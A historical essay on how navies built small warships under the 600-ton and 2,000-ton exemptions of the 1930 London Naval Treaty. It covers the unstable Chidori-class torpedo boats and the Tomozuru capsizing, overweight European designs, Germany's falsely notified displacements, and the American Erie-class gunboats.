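A centre of gravity 30 cm higher than planned, as the builders later found in the *Chidori*, takes 30 cm off the metacentric height. For a boat weighing 600 tons and tilted by 20 degrees, the loss is 600 × 0.30 × 0.342, or about 62 ton-metres. How serious this is depends on the metacentric height the designers had planned, which in small warships was usually less than a metre:

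| Planned metacentric height | Planned righting moment at 20° | After a 30 cm rise | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 m | 185 ton-metres | 123 ton-metres | 33% |
| 0.7 m | 144 ton-metres | 82 ton-metres | 43% |
| 0.5 m | 103 ton-metres | 41 ton-metres | 60% |
| 0.3 m | 62 ton-metres | none | 100% |

At larger angles the metacentre moves, and the formula no longer gives the total righting moment. The loss from a higher centre of gravity still follows the same rule and grows with the angle. At 50 degrees, a 30 cm rise reduces the same boat's righting moment by 138 ton-metres, more than twice the loss at 20 degrees.

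### The trials of 1933

Shipbuilders normally weighed a warship's steel, engines and equipment during construction. Kobayashi reports that the yard at Maizuru did the *Chidori*'s weight test only after the launch in April 1933. The boat was 30 tons heavier than planned, and its centre of gravity was 30 cm higher. The designers had already known that the centre of gravity would be rather high and that the boat's success depended on keeping it down.

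The extra 30 tons can hardly explain the whole rise in the centre of gravity. To raise it by 30 cm in a 527-ton boat, the added weight would have had to sit on average about 5.6 metres above the original centre of gravity, roughly at the level of the bridge. Some of the weight in the original plan probably also ended up higher than the designers had calculated. Some accounts put the excess at about 90 tons. If that was in addition to the 527 tons, the boat was over the treaty limit as well as unstable.

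Maizuru told headquarters at once that the boat was not stable enough, and the navy decided to deal with the problem after the sea trials. By then it had started building all four boats. *Chidori Class* (1943), a wartime list by the American Division of Naval Intelligence, dates the start of work on the last, the *Hatsukari*, to 6 April 1933, five days after the *Chidori*'s launch.

In the autumn the *Chidori* turned at 28 knots with the rudder at 15 degrees and immediately rolled more than 30 degrees. A ship leans outwards in a turn because its momentum acts at the centre of gravity, while the sideways resistance of the water acts lower on the hull. A high centre of gravity strengthens the force that tips the ship and weakens the one that brings it back. The trial crew called off the next test, a turn with the rudder at 35 degrees, as too dangerous.

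After several remedies had little effect, the builders added bulges to the sides of the hull. The metacentre's height above the centre of buoyancy depends on the cube of the hull's width at the waterline, so widening the hull by a tenth raises that height by about a third if the weight stays the same. With the bulges, the *Chidori* made the 35-degree turn and rolled only 20 degrees. It then ran at high speed for two days and nights and sailed in the Sea of Japan in winds of 15 metres per second, close to a gale. The navy accepted it in November and gave the *Tomozuru*, the third boat, the same bulges.

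### The night of 12 March 1934

The *Tomozuru* entered service on 24 February 1934. Just over two weeks later, at one in the morning, it left the Sasebo area with the *Chidori* to practise torpedo attacks on the cruiser *Tatsuta*. The weather worsened, and at 3:25 the ships broke off the exercise and turned for port. In Kobayashi's account, the *Tomozuru* rolled so hard that its radio fell off the desk and stopped working, and the crew went on signalling by lamp. The light went out at 4:12. Searchers found the boat early that afternoon, upside down and still afloat.

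The waves had come from behind and to one side, at nearly the same rhythm as the boat's natural roll, so each wave added to the swing from the last. The boat was also carrying a full load of torpedoes and other munitions but little fuel or water, which would have sat low in the hull. This left its centre of gravity more than 1.3 metres above the waterline, and it could not recover from a tilt of 50 degrees. It had been better loaded in the trials. Standard displacement is measured with ammunition on board but no fuel, which is close to this dangerous condition.

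The *Tatsuta* towed the hull to Sasebo. According to the United Press Association's *The Japanese Disaster*, rescuers there heard hammering from inside and passed milk in through a hole. Divers brought out three men.

Accounts of the number of survivors differ. The Otago Daily Times printed an early report that all 106 men on board were lost. Kobayashi writes that rescuers saved thirteen men, three more escaped by themselves before the boat entered the dock, and one hundred died, for a total of 116. Navypedia gives a crew of 113. *Grief in Japan*, a press report sent from Tokyo on 14 March, probably explains the difference. According to the report, twelve men came out alive that morning, but two of them died in hospital, which leaves thirteen survivors including the three who had escaped earlier. The report also lists 15 men found dead and 83 missing. With the two who died in hospital, that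 makes one hundred dead and 113 men in all. Kobayashi seems to have counted the first three survivors twice.

The boat still had a good reputation abroad for a short time after the accident. A week later, a British member of Parliament asked whether the Royal Navy's watertight compartments were as good as those of this Japanese boat "of advanced design", which had stayed afloat upside down. The Admiralty's spokesman replied that he knew only what was in the newspapers (Hansard, 1934).

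### The inquiry and the rebuilding

The navy appointed a commission of 25 under Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura. The dispatch of 14 March had already mentioned a high centre of gravity as the suspected cause, and on 2 April the commission reported that the boat had lacked stability. Kobayashi blames both the officers who demanded such heavy weapons and the shipbuilders who accepted the demand.

Kobayashi adds that Japanese naval officers had assumed their ships would not capsize in any sea. They already had reason to doubt this, because the destroyer *Sawarabi* had capsized in the Formosa Strait in 1932 and 104 men had drowned, according to the Otago Daily Times.

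The navy repaired the *Tomozuru* and rebuilt the whole class. According to Navypedia, it replaced the turrets with three lighter 12 cm guns in open shields, removed one of the two pairs of torpedo tubes, and took a level off the bridge. The changes to the weapons saved more than 60 tons, about half the armament's original weight, and the yard added 98 tons of solid ballast. Speed fell to 28 knots. The standard displacement rose to 600 tons, exactly the treaty limit, though the designers may have aimed for that figure or it may be rounded.

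Kobayashi's date of 1934–35 for the navy's remodelling work is more believable than Navypedia's date of late 1936 for the rebuilding, because the navy had little reason to leave boats it knew to be dangerous unaltered for over two years. Navypedia also says the second boat, the *Manazuru*, was not finished until November 1934, although it was in the same flotilla as the *Tomozuru* that February. In April 1936 the navy's technical department drew up a separate stability standard for the class, *千鳥型水雷艇復原性能標準* (1936).

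The navy cancelled the other sixteen boats and checked the stability of its whole fleet. The carrier *Ryujo*, the *Mogami* cruisers, three classes of destroyer, the submarine tender *Taigei* and several classes of minelayer, minesweeper and submarine chaser all failed to meet the stability standard. Each ship got its own plan of alterations, and designers started again on the ships still under construction. In September 1935, a typhoon broke the bows off two *Fubuki* destroyers. The navy then returned to riveting for the most important parts of its hulls, as Kobayashi writes in *The 4th Fleet incident*.

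### The treaty or the naval staff

Kobayashi treats the treaties as part of the cause. They limited the number and size of Japan's ships, so the navy tried to compensate by fitting more weapons on each one, which made the ships unsafe. The connection is direct for the *Chidori* class. Without a limit on total destroyer tonnage, the navy would have had much less reason to cancel its 1,000-ton ship, which could have carried three guns and four torpedo tubes far more easily. Clause (a) also encouraged overloading, because the treaty did not count the guns on a 600-ton boat.

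But the treaty did not ask for 5-inch turrets or 30 knots, and the rebuilt boats are good evidence that the limit itself was not the problem. They weighed 600 tons, kept three guns and two torpedo tubes, and served as escorts until late in the Second World War. A safe torpedo boat was therefore possible under clause (a), at the price of two knots, two tubes and slightly smaller guns. If 527 tons is the right figure for the original design, the designers even had 73 tons to spare, which they could have spent on ballast or a wider hull. (On the higher estimate of the excess weight, they had nothing to spare.)

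The fleet review also counts against blaming the exemption. The *Fubuki* destroyers, which Japan designed in the 1920s when no treaty limited how many destroyers it could build, were also top-heavy, as were minesweepers from before 1930. Japan's habit of loading ships heavily therefore predated Article 8. The Washington Treaty may have encouraged the habit by leaving Japan with fewer battleships than its rivals, but that would be a much less direct influence than a 600-ton limit.

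The navy also had two clear warnings, from the weight test and the first trial, before it sent the *Tomozuru* to sea. The treaty best explains why Japan wanted a destroyer's weapons on so small a hull. But the navy itself failed to reduce those weapons when the first boat proved unstable, and that failure seems to deserve most of the blame for the deaths.

### How Japan classed the Otori class

The navy replaced the sixteen cancelled boats with an order for sixteen of a new design, the *Otori* class, and built eight. Each had three 12 cm guns and three torpedo tubes. Navypedia lists their power as 19,000 horsepower, their speed as 30.5 knots, and their standard displacement as 840 tons.

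At that weight they were destroyers under Article 15, not exempt vessels, and Japan should have reported each one within a month of laying its keel. They were 240 tons too heavy for clause (a), and clause (b) ruled them out for both their torpedoes and their speed. This time the excess weight looks deliberate, since the hull was 6.5 metres longer than the *Chidori*'s and the engines had over 70 per cent more power.

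Inside the navy, however, they were classed as torpedo boats. A ministry order catalogued by the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records (JACAR), *No.1004 April 14, 1936 Torpedo Boat Otori and Destroyers Harusame, Kawakaze* (1936), covers the *Otori* and three destroyers but labels them separately. Another, JACAR's *No.2999 November 16, 1936 Torpedo Boat Kari Works Summary Table Change Authorization* (1936), calls the *Otori*'s sister ship *Kari* a torpedo boat. Both are secret papers about building schedules, and they show how the navy classed the ships but not what it told other governments.

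Japan may never have made a formal declaration, since an exempt vessel needed none. The best clue to what foreigners believed is an American recognition sheet from the Division of Naval Intelligence (1943). It covers both classes and gives their standard displacement as 527–595 tons. Since 527 was the published figure for the *Chidori* class in 1934, 595 was probably the figure circulating for the *Otori*. The sheet describes the two classes as identical except for their bridges. It gives a length of 268 feet, although the *Otori* was 290 feet long, and at most 9,000 horsepower, less than half the real figure.

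A ship of 840 tons is 41 per cent heavier than one of 595 tons. Naval Gazing puts the excess a navy could conceal at about 30 per cent, yet American intelligence still had the wrong figure for these ships in June 1943, a year and a half into the war with Japan. The 30 per cent estimate applies when foreign navies are looking closely, and they may not have taken much trouble over a small escort.

The effect on Japan's treaty total was small. The Division of Naval Intelligence lists only three of the eight ships as complete by the treaty's deadline at the end of 1936. Those three totalled 2,520 tons, or 2.4 per cent of the destroyer allowance. If Japan gave no notice, the failure covered all eight ships, because the navy laid their keels between November 1934 and May 1936, while the treaty was in force. In 1937, after the treaty expired, the navy cancelled the remaining eight boats and ordered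 submarine chasers instead.

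## European warships declared at about 600 tons

France, Italy and Germany built fast torpedo boats to fit the 600-ton limit in clause (a), as Japan had done with the *Chidori* class. Britain kept a class of slow patrol sloops under the same limit. The French, Italian and German designs all exceeded the limit by at least some accounts. The weights below are in treaty tons, with a range where accounts differ or boats varied.

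| Class | Built | Standard displacement | Guns above 3 inches | Torpedo tubes | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *La Melpomène* (France) | 12 | 600 to 680 tons | two, 3.9-inch | 2 | 34.5 knots |
| *Spica* (Italy), first pair | 2 | 605 to 630 tons | three, 3.9-inch | 4 | 34 knots |
| *Spica*, later boats | 30 | 640 to 785 tons | three, 3.9-inch | 4 | 34 knots |
| *Kingfisher* (Britain) | 9 | 510 to 580 tons | one, 4-inch | none | 20 knots |
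| Type 35 (Germany) | 12 | 839 to 859 tons | one, 4.1-inch | 6 | 35 knots |

### France's La Melpomène class

According to Navypedia's *La Melpomène torpedo boats*, the French navy first considered a Mediterranean escort with two 75 mm guns and four small torpedo tubes. The twelve boats it ordered, eight in its 1931 programme and four in 1932, instead carried two 100 mm guns and two tubes for much larger torpedoes, and had engines of 22,000 horsepower.

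Two French books on the class give different weights for the boats. *Les torpilleurs de 600 tW du type "la Melpomène"* (Salou, 2004) uses 600 tW, and *Les torpilleurs légers français (1937-1945)* (Saibène, 2004) uses 610 t. The tW is the "Washington" ton used in the treaties and the t is the metric tonne, so the two figures are about equal. Reference works that list the boats at 610 tons therefore make them appear slightly over the limit, although France declared them at exactly the limit.

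Navypedia lists a standard displacement of 680 tons and 895 fully loaded, while the usual figures are 610 and 834. Fuel and the other items excluded from standard displacement come to 215 tons in Navypedia's figures and 224 in the usual ones, so the difference is in the weight of the ship itself rather than in what was counted. If 680 is right, the boats were 11 to 13 per cent over the 600-ton limit, depending on whether Navypedia uses metric or long tons.

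The boats were very manoeuvrable, but Navypedia calls their stability dreadful and their seaworthiness clearly inadequate. The *Branlebas* sank in a storm off the south coast of England on 14 December 1940, with a British crew on board. That single loss is consistent with Navypedia's description but is weak evidence for it. Britain had seized six of the class in July 1940 and made little use of them. Germany captured three more at Bizerte in Tunisia, but only one fought under the German flag. A British destroyer badly damaged that boat off Rhodes in September 1943, and its crew scuttled it four days later.

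### Italy's Spica class

Italian designers began work in 1932 on what Navypedia describes as a much reduced version of the *Freccia* class destroyer. They saved weight by using 100 mm guns and 450 mm torpedoes, both smaller than a destroyer's, and by accepting a short range. *Background of the Spica Torpedo Boats*, an article on the Italian military history site Comando Supremo, argues that a short range mattered little to a navy that expected to fight in the Mediterranean.

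The Italian weights are harder to establish than the French ones. In October 1934 the magazine *Rivista Marittima* reported the launch of the *Spica* and gave its weight as 615 tons, according to Warshipsresearch (2017), a blog that summarises old naval news. If those were metric tonnes, the ship weighed 605 treaty tons. *Torpedo Boats*, a web page adapted from Gino Galuppini's 1982 guide to Italian warships, gives 630 tons for the first boats and 642 and 652 for two of the later groups. Navypedia gives 638 tons for the first two boats, but 775 to 785 for the other thirty.

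The most likely explanation, also from Navypedia, is that the boats were designed to displace 630 to 670 tons but were finished 115 to 150 tons overweight. Galuppini's figures would then be for the design, and Navypedia's for the boats as built. The overload also reduced speed, and many boats that exceeded 37 knots on trial averaged about 30 in service. Comando Supremo gives a still higher figure of 795 long tons, but this is probably in metric tonnes, because 795 tonnes equal 782 treaty tons. Its article also gives 720 tons for a completely empty boat, which would already be over the limit.

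The first pair oddly weighs 140 tons less than the rest, even though all four groups had the same length between perpendiculars, the same engine power, three guns and four tubes. The lower figure for the *Spica* and its sister may be the design weight again.

Navypedia describes the type as too small and weakly armed to fight destroyers, too large a target for torpedo attacks, and short of anti-aircraft and anti-submarine weapons for escort work. Most of the boats nevertheless served as escorts in the war, and some did it well. The *Circe* helped sink four British submarines. In April 1943 the *Cigno* and *Cassiopea* met two British destroyers while escorting a ship to Tunis, and damaged one of them, the *Pakenham*, so badly that the British scuttled it. The *Cigno* was lost in the same fight. Italy sold two of the 32 boats to Sweden in 1940 and lost 23 in the war to all causes. The other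 seven survived.

### Saving tonnage that no treaty limited

Neither France nor Italy had accepted a limit on its total destroyer tonnage, so building exempt boats saved them no treaty tonnage at the time. Navypedia writes that Italy wanted to renew its torpedo craft without using treaty tonnage it needed for destroyers, but also that Italy had not ratified the London agreement and could formally ignore all its limits. Both statements can be true only if Italian planners expected a limit on total tonnage later.

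France and Italy had some reason to expect a tonnage limit. The treaty left room for a later agreement with the two countries. In March 1931 British ministers brokered outline terms between them, but these collapsed within months. The League of Nations drafts of 1930 and 1933 would have limited every navy's total tonnage, not counting exempt vessels. A navy planning in 1931 or 1932 could therefore reasonably expect some kind of limit within a few years, and one that would not cover its 600-ton boats. This remains an inference, because Navypedia cites no Italian document for the motive, and the French case rests on timing alone.

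The two navies' building programmes as the treaty lapsed suggest that they valued the exemption differently. Italy began sixteen more *Spica* boats between October 1936 and September 1937, when the old clause was about to expire or already had. It evidently wanted the type even without the exemption, perhaps because a small escort was cheap and suited Mediterranean distances. France's next torpedo boats, the *Le Fier* class, were ships of 1,010 tonnes, according to Saibène's title. The French navy seems to have accepted the 600-ton limit only while it gained something by doing so.

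### Britain's Kingfisher class

Britain was the only one of the four navies with a limit on its total destroyer tonnage in 1930, and it built the most lightly armed ship. The nine *Kingfisher* sloops were built in three groups of three, at 510, 530 and 580 tons. Each had a single 4-inch gun and sonar, and the first of them carried 40 depth charges, a heavy load for a ship of that size. The last group also had a multiple machine gun for use against aircraft.

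The ships met every condition of clause (b) as well as clause (a), because they had no torpedo tubes, one gun above 3 inches, and a design speed of twenty knots. The Admiralty is usually said to have kept them under 600 tons to use clause (a), but the same ship would still have been exempt at 700 or 1,500 tons. Staying under 600 tons kept open the option of adding torpedoes or speed later, though nothing suggests that the navy planned to do either.

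The ship's purpose explains its size better. The Admiralty wanted a coastal escort that yards could mass-produce in wartime, and which could meanwhile replace old vessels used for fishery protection and anti-submarine training. But the design, a scaled-down destroyer with geared steam turbines, was too elaborate for mass production. The sloop's range was too short for ocean convoys, and its single gun was a poor defence against aircraft, so the navy added machine guns and then 20 mm cannon during the war.

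Most of the class escorted convoys along Britain's east coast. The *Kingfisher* made four evacuation runs at Dunkirk on 31 May and 1 June 1940, and a mine sank the *Pintail* a year later. The design grew by 70 tons, or 14 per cent, over its three groups but never reached the limit.

### Germany's agreement of 1935 and the Type 35

Germany was not a party to the London treaty. The Treaty of Versailles, imposed in 1919, still limited its destroyers to 800 tons and its torpedo boats to 200. On 18 June 1935, Britain agreed in an exchange of notes to a German fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. A record from the Nuremberg trials on the French history site PHDN rounds this to one-third and adds that submarines could reach 45 per cent.

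The ratio applied to each class of ship separately, so Germany needed the same classes as Britain and the same method of measuring displacement. That November, the German naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, reported two new battleships to the Admiralty. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) records that the notice gave their standard displacement by reference to Article 6 of the treaty.

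Germany's share, based on Britain's 150,000 tons of destroyers, was 52,500 tons. Twelve boats at their real weight would have used about 10,100 tons of that, or 19 per cent, but none if they counted as exempt vessels. However, *Torpedoboot 1935*, a page on the enthusiast site German-navy.de, dates the first designs to the end of 1933, eighteen months before the agreement. If the German navy was already designing to 600 tons then, it was preparing for a limit that did not yet apply to it, as France and Italy may also have done.

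The design had six torpedo tubes and a single gun, mounted at the stern to cover the boat's escape after an attack. To reach 35 knots with such a small hull, the designers chose high-pressure boilers, which were already causing trouble in larger German ships. *Torpedoboot 1935* reports that the cramped hull made the machinery even harder to repair.

The boats weighed 859 tons as built, by one common figure. Navypedia's *1935 type torpedo boats* gives 844 tons for the first eight and 839 for the last four. As 844 treaty tons are 858 metric tonnes, the two accounts probably record the same weight in different units. The boats therefore exceeded 600 tons by about 41 per cent, or 43 at most. *Torpedoboot 1935* puts the excess at over 50 per cent, which neither figure supports.

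The 600-ton label also stopped bringing any advantage before the first boat was launched. German yards laid the first keels on 14 November 1936, less than seven weeks before the 1930 treaty expired, and began five of the twelve boats after it expired. The definitions of 1936 put a 600-ton torpedo boat in the same class as a destroyer. According to the Nuremberg record, a further agreement between Britain and Germany in 1937 obliged each to give full details of its building at least four months in advance. The first boat was launched that November. By then the German navy had accepted a narrow, lightly built hull for the sake of the 600-ton limit, which the boats exceeded by some 240 tons.

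Accounts differ on how the boats behaved at sea. *Torpedoboot 1935* calls them very bad sea boats and blames the light construction, adding that the fault took until the end of 1940 to fix. Other accounts describe excellent sea boats that shipped a lot of water over the bow when heading into waves. Both descriptions are consistent with the repairs made in 1941, when the yards rebuilt the bows of several boats and lengthened them by almost three metres. The metacentric height was 0.74 metres, and none of the class capsized.

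They rarely did the work Germany built them for. In November 1940 a group of them sailed to attack convoys off Scotland, ran into a minefield and lost *T6*. Five helped escort two battleships up the Channel in February 1942. Otherwise they escorted other ships or spent long periods in reserve and at the navy's torpedo school.

### What a foreign navy could work out

Nobody had to report exempt vessels, so a foreign attaché had to start from magazines, launch ceremonies and whatever was visible from the quay. Magazines were only partly reliable. The German journal *Schiffbau* described the French boats in September 1937 (summarised in Warshipsresearch, 2017). It gave the correct length and engine power, but a range of 1,800 miles on 90 tons of fuel at 18 knots, where Navypedia gives 1,000 miles on 170 tons at 20 knots. *Schiffbau*'s figures work out to more than three times the distance per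 ton, far more than the two-knot difference in speed can explain. The journal also took the boats for submarine chasers, strongly built for ramming, which was close to the original French idea but not to the ship France built.

Dimensions are more useful than press reports, because they allow a rough check of the weight:

weight in tonnes = length × breadth × draught × block coefficient × 1.025

The first three terms, in metres, give the volume of a box that just holds the underwater part of the hull. The block coefficient is the share of that box the hull fills, and 1.025 is the weight of a cubic metre of seawater in tonnes. Fast destroyers fill roughly half the box, and the slimmest fill somewhat less.

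A box with the length, beam and draught that Navypedia gives for a fully fuelled Type 35 boat would displace about 2,135 tonnes of water. The boat's real loaded weight is 52 per cent of that, which is normal. A true 600-ton boat carrying the same 200 tons of oil would come to only 38 per cent, which would require an implausibly thin hull. Anyone with accurate dimensions could have seen that the declared figure was wrong. The same calculation for *La Melpomène* gives 47 per cent at Navypedia's loaded weight and 44 per cent at the lighter one. Both are plausible, so the method would detect an excess of 40 per cent but not one of 10 per cent.

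Displacement also depends on the draught, which is the hardest of the three measurements to take from outside because it is under water. The German navy took advantage of this by giving false figures for draught and displacement. A German naval staff note of February 1938, now in Harvard Law School's Nuremberg collection, lists the particulars of the navy's battleships. It gives one figure each for length and breadth, but both "actual" and "notified" figures for displacement and draught. The attaché's notice of 1935 had given the *Scharnhorst*'s true length and breadth.

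Maiolo's *'I Believe the Hun is Cheating'* (1996), whose title states such a suspicion, is a study of the Admiralty's technical intelligence on the German navy from 1936 to 1939. It is unclear whether anyone in London had the same suspicion about torpedo boats. A battleship was worth the effort of investigating and, unlike an exempt boat, had an official figure to check.

### False figures and honest overweight

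A ship can exceed its planned weight because designers underestimate it or because a navy adds equipment during construction. The battleships, however, are a clear case of a navy knowing the true figure and giving another. According to the trial transcript on PHDN, the *Scharnhorst* displaced 31,300 tons against the 26,000 notified, and two later designs were also about 20 per cent over their notified weights. The decision to hide the excess came from the country's leadership. In *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials*, the defence counsel for Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, asks Raeder why Hitler had not wanted to reveal the extra displacement in 1934.

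There is no comparable evidence for the Type 35. The prosecutor read out only three battleships from the list, so the transcript does not show whether the list also included smaller ships. The navy must have known that it was building ships much bigger than 600 tons, because an excess of 240 tons is too large to have built up unnoticed during construction, and three years passed between the first designs and the first keels. But the navy may have kept using "600-ton boat" as an internal name without anyone telling the British that the ships displaced 600 tons.

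For Italy the answer probably changes over time. An excess of 5 per cent in the first pair is within ordinary error, and the *Chidori* had come out 30 tons overweight on a smaller hull. By the time Italy ordered its last sixteen boats, the navy could weigh finished ones and knew the design's true displacement. It had no duty to report this, and no treaty limit to break. The same is true of France, whose excess of perhaps 70 tons could easily have come from the heavier guns and torpedoes that replaced the original armament.

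The German case is the only one that a single document could settle. Germany began building its last two Type 35 boats in July and August 1938, and the 1937 agreement required it to send Britain their particulars first. If that notice gave 600 tons, Germany lied, and if it gave 840, Germany dropped the old figure as soon as it had to put one in writing.

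## The American Erie class and other sloops of 2,000 tons

Clause (b) exempted larger and slower ships than the torpedo boats that Japan and the European navies built under clause (a). The United States built two gunboats to fit it, the *Erie* and the *Charleston*. Each had a standard displacement of 2,000 tons, a design speed of twenty knots, four 6-inch guns and no torpedo tubes. Both ships were at the clause's limits in every respect except gun calibre, which could have been 6.1 inches.

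### Designing the gunboat, 1931 to 1932

Admiral Pratt had argued in London for a limit of twenty knots instead of eighteen. In January 1931 he informally asked the navy's designers for a gunboat. According to *Ship History*, an account on a memorial site for the *Erie*, he first wanted it for service in Central America. Japan's invasion of Manchuria later that year convinced him it would also be useful in the Far East. Pratt attended every meeting at which the General Board discussed the class.

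Pratt may have had such a ship in mind earlier. Price (1989), in *A Study of the General Board of the U.S. Navy, 1929-1933*, quotes him warning the Board in November 1930 that destroyers might spend months escorting convoys before they met an enemy fleet. For escort duty, Pratt said, the torpedo "would do you very little good", while heavy gunfire would help a great deal. The Board took little notice, partly because its members disliked his support for President Hoover's administration. Clause (b) allowed this combination of large guns and no torpedoes. The gunboat could therefore have been Pratt's second attempt at a gun-armed escort, though the only evidence is the timing and the similar reasoning.

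The Americans lost little by giving up torpedoes. Price describes how the Board decided in 1930 to remove them even from American heavy cruisers, to save weight for guns, aircraft and armour. Japan's naval staff, by contrast, had wanted four torpedo tubes on a 600-ton boat.

Captain Royal Ingersoll, the head of fleet training, listed many uses for the gunboat. It would screen the fleet against destroyers and submarines, support attacks by destroyers, lay mines, escort convoys, direct the fleet's submarines, support landings, and rescue airmen from the sea near slow carriers. In peacetime it would show the flag. Some of this was optimistic, since a twenty-knot ship could hardly support destroyer attacks. But *Ship History* points out that the American battle line cruised at no more than twenty knots, so the treaty's speed limit did not prevent a gunboat from staying with the battleships.

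The designers produced seven schemes, lettered A to G. They drew A and B in August 1931 and D to G between 22 June and 7 September 1932. *Ship History* dates Scheme C to October 1932, probably an error for October 1931, because otherwise C would have come after G. They also drew an eighth, H, which the Board considered only briefly. The Board debated 5-inch or 6-inch guns, single or twin mountings, diesel engines or steam turbines, and whether to carry aircraft. It also discussed whether to call the ship a gunboat or, less aggressively, a sloop.

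In November 1932 the Board chose a modified version of Scheme G, with steam turbines and four 6-inch guns in single mountings, two forward and two aft. The raked bow kept spray off the forward guns, and the overhanging stern left room for mines or depth charges. Pratt insisted on a floatplane. Navypedia's *ERIE patrol gunboats (1936)* notes that the ship had no space for a catapult, so a crane lowered the aircraft into the water for take-off.

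The four 6-inch guns used up the treaty's allowance for guns above 3 inches, so the gunboats could not add 5-inch guns, which could also fire at aircraft. According to Navypedia, the designers could not find room for them anyway. For air defense, the gunboats relied on sixteen 1.1-inch barrels in four mountings, which the treaty did not count.

Each ship displaced about 2,800 tons fully loaded. Navypedia lists 489 tons of fuel, which leaves over 300 tons of the difference from standard displacement unexplained. That is a lot for reserve boiler water, the only other item the treaty excluded. The ships may have been somewhat over 2,000 tons by the treaty's rule, or the full-load weight may include equipment added later.

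### Funding and cost

The navy had a design but no money to build it. Congress authorised no new warships during Hoover's presidency, and Hoover suspended construction in his last budget. After the election of 1932, the incoming Navy Secretary, Claude Swanson, and Representative Carl Vinson promoted warships as unemployment relief. They argued that labour accounted for 85 per cent of shipbuilding costs and that the navy could award contracts within 90 days.

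Franklin Roosevelt accepted the argument. The National Industrial Recovery Act, which he signed on 16 June 1933, let him order warships within the terms of the London treaty. On the same day he approved 238 million dollars for 32 ships, including the two gunboats. The New York Navy Yard laid the keel of the *Erie* in December 1934, more than a year after the contract's official start, because the plans took longer than expected. The ship entered service on 1 July 1936 without its main guns, which the yard mounted that October.

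Press reports in 1933 put the price of each gunboat at between 2 and 4 million dollars. *Ship History* records that the navy gave Congress a figure of $6,047,216 for the *Erie* in December 1937. The hull and machinery cost $4,700,216, more than the highest press estimate for the whole ship, and the armour, guns and ammunition cost $1,347,000. Two gunboats at the full price would have taken about 5 per cent of the money for all 32 ships. One source of expense was the main gun, a model the navy fitted to no other class.

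### Did the treaty allow armour on a sloop?

The Board also concluded that the treaty allowed a sloop to carry armour, and it had to decide how much the design could bear. The navy gave the ships a belt 3.5 inches (89 mm) thick along the sides of the machinery spaces. Plates 2 to 3 inches thick protected the ammunition magazines, and a deck of 1 to 1.25 inches covered the machinery and magazines. The conning tower, a protected post for controlling the ship in battle, had 4-inch sides.

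This was heavy protection for so small a ship. Destroyers and most sloops had no armour belt. In Price's account, the Board expected a 4-inch belt on its new aircraft carriers to keep out 6-inch shells, and accepted protection against 5-inch shells on its 10,000-ton cruisers. By that standard, the *Erie*'s belt should have stopped a destroyer's shells and perhaps some shells from a small cruiser at long range.

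The armour's weight counted towards the 2,000-ton limit. A square metre of 89 mm steel plate weighs about 0.7 tonnes. If the belt was 40 metres long and 2.5 metres deep on each side, it weighed about 140 tonnes, or 7 per cent of the standard displacement, excluding the deck and conning tower armour. The ship's low speed helped to make room for this weight because it allowed smaller engines. The *Erie*'s engines produced 6,200 horsepower, while the French *La Melpomène* boats needed 22,000 to drive less than a third of the displacement at 34.5 knots.

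The wording of Article 8 supports the Board. In the official print held by the National Library of New Zealand, clause (c) bans armour plate on auxiliary vessels, but clause (b), which covers sloops, does not mention it. Both lists are in the same article, so the natural reading is that the delegates did not forbid armour on sloops.

It also makes sense that clause (c) barred armour and clause (b) did not. Clause (c) was for non-combat ships, and armour is good evidence that a navy built a ship to fight. Clause (b) covered warships, so armour on a sloop was consistent with its definition.

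A critic could reply that the delegates exempted sloops because they expected them to be weak. With its armour and 6-inch guns, the *Erie* was close to a small, slow cruiser. Without the exemption, its weight or its guns alone would have made it a cruiser under Article 15. Perhaps the delegates left armour out of clause (b) only because they did not imagine anyone would put much of it on a 2,000-ton ship. The Board evidently did not find the answer obvious either, even with Pratt at its meetings to explain what the delegates had meant.

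Still, Article 8 listed forbidden features and did not set a general rule that exempt ships must be weak. The naval powers could also have corrected the omission in the treaty of March 1936, which they signed two months after the *Erie*'s launch. Its new definition of minor war vessels, in the official print at the National Library of New Zealand, still did not ban armour, although its definition of auxiliary vessels, in the text at NavWeaps, still did. Other governments may not have known about the *Erie*'s belt, since the United States had no duty to report it. But the drafters had rewritten both definitions and kept the distinction the Board had relied on. The American reading therefore seems fair, and any fault lay in the drafting of the clause.

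### French, Italian and British sloops

Other navies used the same type of ship in different ways. The table compares the main designs with the treaty limits, which did not bind France or Italy in practice.

| Class | Built | Standard displacement | Guns above 3 inches | Design speed | Main influence on the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause (b) limit | any number | 2,000 tons | four, up to 6.1-inch | 20 knots | |
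| *Erie* (United States) | 2 | 2,000 tons | four, 6-inch | 20 knots | treaty limits |
| *Bougainville* (France) | 8 | 1,969 tons | three, 5.5-inch | 15.5 knots | colonial duty |
| *Eritrea* (Italy) | 1 | about 2,170 tons | four, 4.7-inch | 18 to 20 knots | colonial duty |
| *Grimsby* (Britain and the Commonwealth) | 13 | 990 tons | two to four, 4-inch or 4.7-inch | 16.5 knots | overseas patrol and escort |
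| *Bittern* (Britain) | 3 | up to 1,190 tons | six, 4-inch, in the *Bittern* itself | 18.75 knots | escort |

The *Bougainville* class, whose size may have influenced the 2,000-ton limit, was built for colonial service. It had diesel engines, which use little fuel on a long voyage, a range of about 9,000 miles at ten knots, and a seaplane to patrol coasts where France had few airfields. The ships were more than four knots slower than the treaty allowed, so the exemption is unlikely to have shaped their design. Two of them fought each other off Gabon in November 1940, when the Free French *Savorgnan de Brazza* sank the Vichy French *Bougainville*.

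Italy built the *Eritrea* for its East African colonies, where the ship also supported submarines. Its four guns and its speed of up to twenty knots would have satisfied the treaty, but it was about 170 tons too heavy. A navy designing to clause (b) would have tried to cut the excess, so the limit probably had little influence on the ship. When British forces closed in on the Italian base at Massawa in 1941, the *Eritrea* escaped to Japan, a voyage on which its long range was more useful than a few extra knots would have been.

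The British sloops were far below the 2,000-ton limit. The *Grimsby* class was half the size of the *Erie* and patrolled distant stations in peacetime, with escort work planned for war. Some carried a 3-inch anti-aircraft gun, which did not count towards the treaty's limit of four guns larger than 3 inches. Although the treaty did not determine the sloops' size, the exemption benefited Britain considerably. If all thirteen ships of the class had counted as destroyers, they would have used about 12,900 tons, or 8.6 per cent of the Commonwealth's destroyer allowance.

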